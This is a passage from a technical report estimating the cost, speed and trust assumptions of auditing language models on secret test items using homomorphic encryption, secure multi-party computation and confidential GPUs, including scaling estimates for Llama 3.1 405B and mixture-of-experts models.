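The score should be treated with some caution because homomorphic encryption replaces softmax, SiLU and the other non-linear functions with polynomials. Jayashankar and colleagues checked the 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions because the 128-token limit kept them from running standard benchmarks. The program also handles only one prompt length, so shorter items need padding and the longest LAMBADA passages need a larger version of the program. An auditor would want to rehearse on an open model first.

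### Written answers are another matter

Cerium processes a prompt but doesn't yet store earlier K and V rows for decoding, which its makers leave to future work. For generating text, the fastest homomorphic figure so far has been Cachemir's 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100. But Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, rebuilt Cachemir in their own software and got 8.16 minutes per token on the same type of GPU, with the same text length of 512 tokens. Both figures come from adding up timings of separate parts. The two teams overlap, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap, and a budget should use the slower figure.

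ROSETTA takes 5.18 minutes per token. It combines two encryption schemes. The packed scheme puts tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext but can only add and multiply them, while the table scheme handles one number at a time but can look up any function in a table. To compute softmax, a decoding step needs an exponential for every earlier token but only one reciprocal, that of the exponentials' sum. Using the packed scheme for the exponentials and the table scheme for the reciprocal took 22.2 seconds for 1,024 tokens on an ordinary processor, compared with 44.1 seconds for the packed scheme alone and 57.9 seconds for the table scheme alone.

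A single table has only about 2,000 entries, too few for the wide range of numbers in a large model. Yu, Ding and colleagues therefore divide the range into segments, each with its own table, and draw straight lines between the entries. On LAMBADA, this method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 1.3%, while an older system that used one table raised it by 23%.

At 5.18 minutes per token, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens would take one machine almost five years and cost about $155,000. With the slower timing for Yu and colleagues' Cachemir, the same answers would take nearly eight years and cost $245,000, five times the estimate given earlier in this report. Using more machines would reduce the time but not the cost. Although this encryption makes one-pass items cheap, it is among the most expensive ways to audit written answers.

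### Shuffling instead of encrypting

In *PermLLM*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated each token in about 3 seconds with ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, over a simulated 1-gigabit link with a 10-millisecond round trip. Each token needed only about 20 MB of traffic.

The system uses secret sharing with triples from a helper for the matrix multiplications, and it reuses one set of masks for the weights. It takes a shortcut in the non-linear steps. Suppose the parties hold shares of 2, −1 and 5 and need SiLU of each. The company picks a secret order, and the protocol gives the auditor the actual numbers in that order, say 5, 2, −1. The auditor applies SiLU with ordinary arithmetic, and the parties turn the results back into shares in the original order. This takes only three rounds and needs no comparison keys or polynomials.

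The auditor therefore sees the true values inside the company's model at every layer, and only their order is secret. Their sum, maximum and minimum are the same in any order. The auditor chooses the questions, and each of the thousands of items in an audit reveals thousands of such facts about the model. No proof rules out that someone could work back from these facts to the weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that hiding the order is safe in practice because 4,096 numbers have more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders, but this measures only how hard it is to guess an order blindly. They name the non-standard security assumption as their main limitation.

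A second shortcut weakens the secret sharing. Graphics processors compute faster with fractions than with whole numbers modulo a power of two, so the system hides each number by adding noise about 100 times as large. This makes a single value hard to read, but a party that saw the same value 10,000 times under fresh noise could average the noise down to the size of the value. The helper also knows the secret order used in each shuffle, so an auditor who colluded with it could undo them all.

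The company bears most of the extra risk. In return, it would get an audit of 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 17 days on one set of machines, plus the time for the helper's preparation. A company might accept that risk for an older model whose weights have lost most of their value, but probably not for its newest one.

### Confidential hardware

A confidential processor decrypts the data only inside the chip or its protected memory, so the computation runs at nearly full speed. In the TRUCE test, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.05298 seconds per item for Llama2-7B on an H100 and 0.05354 seconds in confidential mode, an increase of 1%. The 5,153 items would take under five minutes and cost less than a dollar. The two sides send the model and the items to the machine once, about 25.5 GB in all.

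Overheads were larger in other tests. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on protected Intel processors. They report that throughput fell by under 10% and the time per token rose by under 20%. On H100s, throughput fell by 4% to 8%. When the work was split across two processors, the overhead of one type of protection grew to between 12% and 24%, because the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between them.

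*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 62.8% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. The set-up used compact 8-bit weights and highly optimized software, which made runs very short, so the fixed work of encrypting data sent to the graphics processor probably took up a larger share of the time. For an audit with one-token answers, the time to the first token is a better measure, and its overhead was 38% for 32-token prompts and 11% for 1,024-token prompts. Even the largest of these slowdowns would add only minutes to the LAMBADA audit.

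The two sides give up independence from the manufacturer, because they have to trust its design, its keys and its online services. Before they send any data, they request an attestation from the machine, which is a signed report on its hardware and software. For an Nvidia processor, the process is roughly this. The verifier sends a random number so that nobody can replay an old report. The processor measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key that traces back to one built into the device. The verifier then checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia also supplies.

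They also have to trust the software inside the protected machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that in a common cloud set-up, an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. Their remedy is to release the decryption keys only to a program that has passed its own attestation, and to disable the functions that copy out its memory.

The hardware can fail too. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, for example by timing how the chip uses its caches. Others have attached a device between a processor and its memory and recovered the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an operator could pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one. Schambach and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks such as cache timing from the threats they consider, and assume that the hardware withstands memory probing.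 Physical attacks also make the machine's location important. If it is in the company's building, the party with the most to gain from reading the test items can open the case.

### Whether the premium is worth paying

The table compares the options for a one-pass audit, from the least trust required to the most. The models and prompt lengths differ somewhat.

| Protection | What the two sides must trust | Time for 5,153 items | Cost |
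|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, malicious security (estimate for LLaMA-7B) | Two of the three servers | at least 19 days | at least $39,000 |
| Homomorphic encryption alone (Cerium) | The company to run the right model correctly | 2.6 days | $1,800–$4,900 |
| Two parties, no dealer (BumbleBee and successors, estimate) | Each other to follow the protocol | 72–268 days | $18,000–$52,000 |
| Two parties with a dealer (Sigma) | Each other and the dealer | 15.5 days | $54,200 |
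| Confidential H100 | The manufacturer and the software on the machine | 5 minutes | under $1 |

Supporters of cryptography argue that its protection doesn't depend on anyone's good conduct or engineering. Rajore and colleagues write that nobody learns more than the result unless somebody breaks the underlying cipher. Jayashankar and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption requires no trust in hardware, software or a helper that must not collude. They think it is worth using when confidentiality matters more than the overhead and the answer can wait, as when a law firm searches a client's documents over several weeks. An audit fits that description well. A leak is also permanent, because the company will still have seen the test items even if the chip maker later fixes the flaw that exposed them.

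Chrapek and colleagues, by contrast, call confidential hardware the only pragmatic way to protect language models today. They put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, and note that confidential hardware runs existing programs almost unchanged. They also cite integrity, since a protected machine can show which program it ran and homomorphic encryption can't. They concede that hardware lacks the formal guarantees of cryptography.

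The estimate of the overhead holds up. On one B200, Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted pass takes about 12,000 times as long as an ordinary one. The ordinary pass takes 0.02 seconds and costs about 0.002 cents, so the encrypted one costs about 24 cents at the same rate. For short answers, the extra cost is now small compared with the price of a question that an expert spent an hour writing. For written answers of 1,000 tokens, it is still roughly $300 to $500 per answer, which makes the case for hardware much stronger.

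The argument about integrity is stronger in an audit than in most uses, because the company gains from a false score. But the company could offset each method's weakness by running the homomorphic computation inside a confidential machine, which would attest to the program and the fingerprint of the weights. If someone then broke the hardware's security, the auditor might get a false score, but the test items would stay secret and the auditor could run them again. The overhead could be well above a few per cent, because Cerium moves nearly a terabyte of weights to the graphics processors in every pass, and confidential mode encrypts that connection.

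## Whether the largest models can be audited this way

The argument that encrypted audits are affordable for the largest models assumes that the cost at 7 billion parameters is bearable, that it grows no faster than the model's size, that test items are short, and that the company can tell the auditor how its model is built. If these assumptions hold, auditing a model 60 times as large as Llama2-7B costs at most 60 times as much, or about $3.3 million for the 5,153 items.

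### Is the cost at 7 billion parameters bearable?

Researchers disagree about this, even for the same system. Rajore and colleagues call Sigma's overhead "tractable", while Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) cite Sigma as the state of the art in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* but call secure inference "still impractical for today's LLMs".

Rajore and colleagues report 12.27 seconds for a 100-token test item, while Rathee and colleagues measure the wait for the first token after a 1,024-token prompt. The latter have chatbots and coding assistants in mind, where a user waits for every reply. They report 23 seconds and 15.9 GB for a model with 137 million parameters, and expect about 6.5 minutes and 240 GB at 7 billion. An auditor running 5,153 passes at 6.5 minutes each would need 23 days, which is slow but possible.

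Gupta and colleagues put the slowdown for the 7-billion-parameter model at 73 times, but believe there are "several use-cases where such an overhead is acceptable".

All three teams leave the keys out of their figures. The curve fitted earlier to Sigma's key sizes gives roughly 3 TB per party for a 1,024-token prompt, which would take more than 40 minutes to deliver at 9.4 gigabits per second. With keys included, the LAMBADA audit of Llama2-7B came to $54,200 and 15.5 days.

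Whether that is bearable depends on what evaluators already spend. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of current evaluations, all without encryption:

| Evaluation | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general-assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One model in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
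| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard with eight runs of everything | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $320,000 |

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the same trend, estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

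So $54,200 is within the range that evaluators already pay, but it buys far less. The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each, while the encrypted audit produces one score for one small model on a next-word test. Hugging Face's article also recommends sharing item-level results so that different groups don't pay for the same evaluation twice, but an encrypted audit that outputs only a score produces no item-level results to share.

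A company or a government could afford to pay this much to keep a test secret. Academic groups, safety institutes and journalists would find it harder, since according to Hugging Face they already run out of money before they reach technical limits.

### How cost grows with model size

Gupta and colleagues ran two models of the same family, which makes it possible to compare growth in cost with growth in size:

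| | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 13.0 billion | 1.93× |
| Blocks × width | 32 × 4,096 | 40 × 5,120 | 1.56× |
| Activation functions per pass | 45.1 million | 70.8 million | 1.57× |
| Online traffic | 12.07 GB | 18.90 GB | 1.57× |
| Online time | 23.09 s | 37.59 s | 1.63× |
| Key material for each party | 255 GB | 419 GB | 1.64× |
| Time to generate the keys | 20.13 s | 40.57 s | 2.02× |

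A model's width is how many numbers represent each token. Traffic depends on the number of intermediate values in a pass, which is proportional to the number of blocks times the width. The number of weights is proportional to the number of blocks times the width squared, because both sides of the weight matrices grow with the width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the weights but only doubles the traffic. Key material grows slightly faster than traffic because of the weight masks.

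Key generation is an exception, since it grew slightly faster than the model. The dealer has to multiply tables of input masks by tables of weight masks, and that work grows with the number of weights.

Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a wider comparison supports it. From GPT-2 to Llama2-13B, the number of parameters rises about 105-fold, while the number of blocks multiplied by the width rises 22-fold. In Sigma, traffic rises 23-fold, online time 25-fold and key material 29-fold.

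Among the smallest models, key material grows faster than parameter count, partly because of two effects that matter little for models with billions of parameters. From BERT-tiny to BERT-Base, parameters rise 25-fold and key material 51-fold. Huang and colleagues, whose largest model was BERT-Base, also write that the preparation load "grows rapidly with model size". The first effect is that about nine tenths of BERT-tiny's parameters are in the table that turns tokens into rows of numbers, which adds almost no key material. The second is that BERT-tiny runs on 37-bit numbers, while BERT-Base needs 50 bits.

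A model can also grow by adding blocks of the same width. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecMoE* that its cost then rises in proportion to its size. This removes the saving, although the premise still holds.

The saving is also much smaller without a dealer. Rathee and colleagues found that multiplications take up to 95% of BumbleBee's running time, and the work of multiplying encrypted numbers by weights grows with the number of weights. A model 60 times as large as LLaMA-7B would therefore take nearly 60 times as long, or roughly 20 to 75 hours per LAMBADA item instead of 20 to 75 minutes.

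### An estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Meta has published its dimensions: 126 blocks, a width of 16,384 and a feed-forward width of 53,248. Blocks times width is 15.75 times as large as in Llama2-7B. For a 128-token item in Sigma, this gives

12.07 GB × 15.75 = 190 GB of online traffic.

The single-use keys, about 207 GB for Llama2-7B, grow to about 3.3 TB for each party. The masks for the 402 billion weights in the blocks, at eight bytes each, add another 3 TB, bringing the total to 6.3 TB.

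These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Traffic and single-use keys grow with blocks times width. The new model's feed-forward network is relatively wide, so activation functions grow 19-fold. Its K and V tables are relatively narrow, so the number of results to round after multiplying by the weights grows only 14.6-fold. The factor of 15.75 lies between these two.
- 48-bit numbers are still precise enough. Gupta and colleagues used 50 bits for GPT-2, 51 for GPT-Neo and 48 for both Llama2 models, so larger models haven't needed longer numbers so far.
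- The machines have enough memory or very fast disks. The keys for one item and the masked weights take up almost 9 TB, and Sigma's test machines had 1 TB each.
- The processors and links are the same as in Sigma's test.

The online time is less certain. If it grows with the number of blocks times the width, a pass takes about 6 minutes. If part of it grows with the number of weights instead, a pass would take about 9 minutes, based on the two Llama2 timings.

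| | Llama2-7B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Online traffic per item | 12 GB | 190 GB |
| Keys per item for each party, new weight masks | 255 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Keys per item for each party, one set of weight masks | 207 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Online time per item | 23 s | 6–9 min |
| 5,153 items with preparation, one set of weight masks | 13 days | about 9 months |
| Cost of 5,153 items, one set of weight masks | $44,000 | about $700,000 |

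Ten pairs of machines with their own links would cut the nine months to about four weeks. The $700,000 estimate assumes the same cloud prices as before, and using machines with enough memory could add $100,000 or more. If the dealer made new weight masks for every item, the cost would rise to about $1.3 million, plus $250,000 for resending the masked weights.

The growth premise therefore holds, and the cost rises about 16-fold for a 60-fold larger model. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a $700,000 audit would add around 1%. But the audit would cost more than twice as much as running the whole agent leaderboard eight times. At about $137 per item, a sample of 500 items would cost $68,000, which is much closer to current budgets.

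Homomorphic encryption alone may again be cheaper. Cerium is the system that ran Llama3-8B for an estimated $1,800 to $4,900 per audit, and its running time goes to refreshing ciphertexts and multiplying by weights. For the largest models, refreshing should take about 16 times as long and multiplying about 58 times as long, so an audit would cost roughly $28,000 to $280,000. But the encoded weights might need more than 50 TB of memory.

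A company that starts from a public model can also reduce the encrypted computation by fine-tuning only the last blocks, as Rathee and colleagues propose. The earlier blocks remain public, so the client can run them without encryption. If only a quarter of the blocks are secret, the encrypted computation is a quarter as large. Rathee and colleagues also make other changes to the model, and report running times 3.6 to 11.3 times shorter while typically keeping over 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. The audit is only meaningful if the company's customers also use this modified model. A company that trained its own model from scratch gains nothing unless it publishes part of it.

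### Models that use only part of their weights

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In each block, they replace the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

The choice of experts can reveal the question. In *CryptoMoE*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that two of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeekMoE were especially active on mathematics problems. *CipherGenome* (2026), a paper on encrypted genome models, cites work that reconstructed much of the input text from the expert choices alone. In an audit, a company that saw these choices could recover much of the test set. The auditor could also learn what the company's experts specialize in.

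The obvious way to hide which experts a token uses is to run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. QWenMoE uses 4 of 60 experts per token, so this takes 15 times as much expert computation.

Shen and colleagues select the expert secretly before running it. Suppose three experts have the weights 4, 5 and 9 in the same position and the router picks the middle one. The parties compute an encrypted list of selection bits, 0, 1 and 0. The company multiplies each weight by its encrypted bit and adds the results:

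0 × 4 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 9 = 5.

The company now has the right weight in encrypted form without knowing which expert it came from, and the parties run just one expert.

Shen and colleagues tested secret selection on Switch-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 experts that uses one per token. For an 8-token input at 1 gigabit per second, secret selection took 12.1 minutes and used 2.91 GB, while running all the experts with BumbleBee took 32.3 minutes and used 19.13 GB. Selection saves little time when there are few experts. With 32, it took 7.37 minutes and BumbleBee took 7.88. The time for secret selection rises with the number of experts because the company still has to multiply every expert's weights by a selection bit. They couldn't test 256 experts because their machines ran out of memory.

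*SecureRouter* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole models, using oblivious transfer to fetch the parameters of a secretly chosen model from a pool.

Zhou and colleagues hide the choice of experts by giving every expert the same number of places for tokens. The protocol fills any empty places with dummy tokens. If too many tokens are routed to an expert, it keeps those with the highest router scores and drops the others from that expert. The company therefore sees every expert process the same number of tokens, whatever the question.

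The table shows the time and traffic per token on a 3-gigabit link, in batches of 16 inputs and with twice as many places as the average load requires.

| Model | Choice revealed | All experts run | Choice hidden with fixed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 6.9 billion | 0.34 min, 0.58 GB | 0.99 min, 3.82 GB | 0.36 min, 1.31 GB |
| QWenMoE, 14.3 billion | 0.64 min, 1.09 GB | 1.98 min, 7.61 GB | 0.56 min, 1.76 GB |
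| DeepSeekMoE, 16.4 billion | 0.83 min, 1.33 GB | 2.33 min, 9.16 GB | 0.76 min, 2.46 GB |

Hiding which experts process each token is sometimes faster than revealing it. When every expert has the same number of tokens, the program can pack tokens for different experts into the same ciphertext, which saves more time than the secret sorting adds.

At these rates, a 75-token item on DeepSeekMoE would take 57 minutes and 185 GB. The time is within the 20 to 75 minutes estimated for a 7-billion-parameter model without experts, although DeepSeekMoE has more than twice as many parameters.

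Dropping tokens changes the model that the auditor is testing. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell by at most half a point, but OLMoE lost 1.6 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. That loss is larger than the 1.25-point sampling error of the full LAMBADA audit. Whether a token is dropped also depends on the other items in the batch, so the same question could get different answers in different batches. Running all the experts avoids both problems but takes about three times as long.

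Zhou and colleagues also tried fixed places on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, and it kept 98.8% of its accuracy. They measured only accuracy for this model, because an encrypted run would have needed more memory than their machine had.

These systems have no dealer, but counting activation functions gives an idea of what a system like Sigma would need. DeepSeek-V3 evaluates about 3 times as many per token as Llama2-7B. Running all its experts would raise this to 87 times, while using fixed places with double capacity would raise it to about 6 times. Llama 3.1 405B evaluates 19 times as many as Llama2-7B. If secret routing works at this scale, auditing a mixture of experts could take fewer resources than auditing a smaller model that uses all its weights.

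### Are test items short?

The cost estimates for large models assume 128-token items with one-token answers, and longer prompts would cost more. When Gupta and colleagues increased GPT-2's input length eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, Sigma's online time rose 14-fold and its traffic 19-fold. For Llama 3.1 405B, the earlier curve for key sizes suggests that each party would need about 46 TB of single-use keys for one 1,024-token item. Sending both parties their keys would cost almost $1,900.

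Many important evaluations are longer still, because they give a model tools and let it work through a task. Limiting their length can distort the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on computation changes an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

Encryption is far from able to handle tests like MLE-Bench. One run with OpenAI's o1-preview produced 15 million output tokens. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sending the keys for that many tokens would cost about $13 million, even without counting attention to earlier text, compared with about $5,500 for the ordinary run.

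An auditor can still learn a lot from short questions, and may not need many of them. Hugging Face's article cites a method that reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. Running 100 short items on Llama 3.1 405B would cost $13,700, at $137 each. The best available method for agent benchmarks shrinks them only 2- to 3.5-fold.

The premise therefore holds for tests of knowledge and short judgments, but not for tests of what a model can do with time and tools.

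### Can the company disclose its architecture?

Rajore et al., Gupta et al. and Rathee et al. all assume that both parties know the architecture. The parties carry out the computation together, so at every step each must know which operation comes next, how large the tables are and which key to use. The dealer needs the same information to make the right keys, so a third organization learns the architecture too.

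This means disclosing the number of blocks, their widths, the number of attention heads, the type of activation function and, for a mixture of experts, how many experts there are and how many each token uses. Anyone with these numbers can work out the model's size. For Llama2-7B, the blocks contain

32 × (4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008) = 6.48 billion weights.

A competitor could also estimate how much the company spends to serve each token and copy design choices that took many experiments to find. Some companies keep this information secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023.

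A confidentiality agreement with the auditor and the dealer may be enough for some companies. A company could also hide the model's exact dimensions by padding it. Each part of a block adds its output to its input, so a block whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. A company whose model has 100 blocks could add 26 empty ones and disclose only that the model has at most 126. The auditor sees only masked weights and can't tell which are zero. The audit would cost about 26% more. The company could pad the width in a similar way if it adjusted the normalization steps. But padding can't easily hide a new kind of operation, which may be the part the company most wants to protect.

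With homomorphic encryption alone, the company discloses much less, because it runs the whole model on its own machine. The auditor needs to know how to encrypt the question and read the answer, and it learns the model's width if it looks up the token rows itself. Rajore and colleagues note that confidential hardware can hide the architecture as well as the weights.
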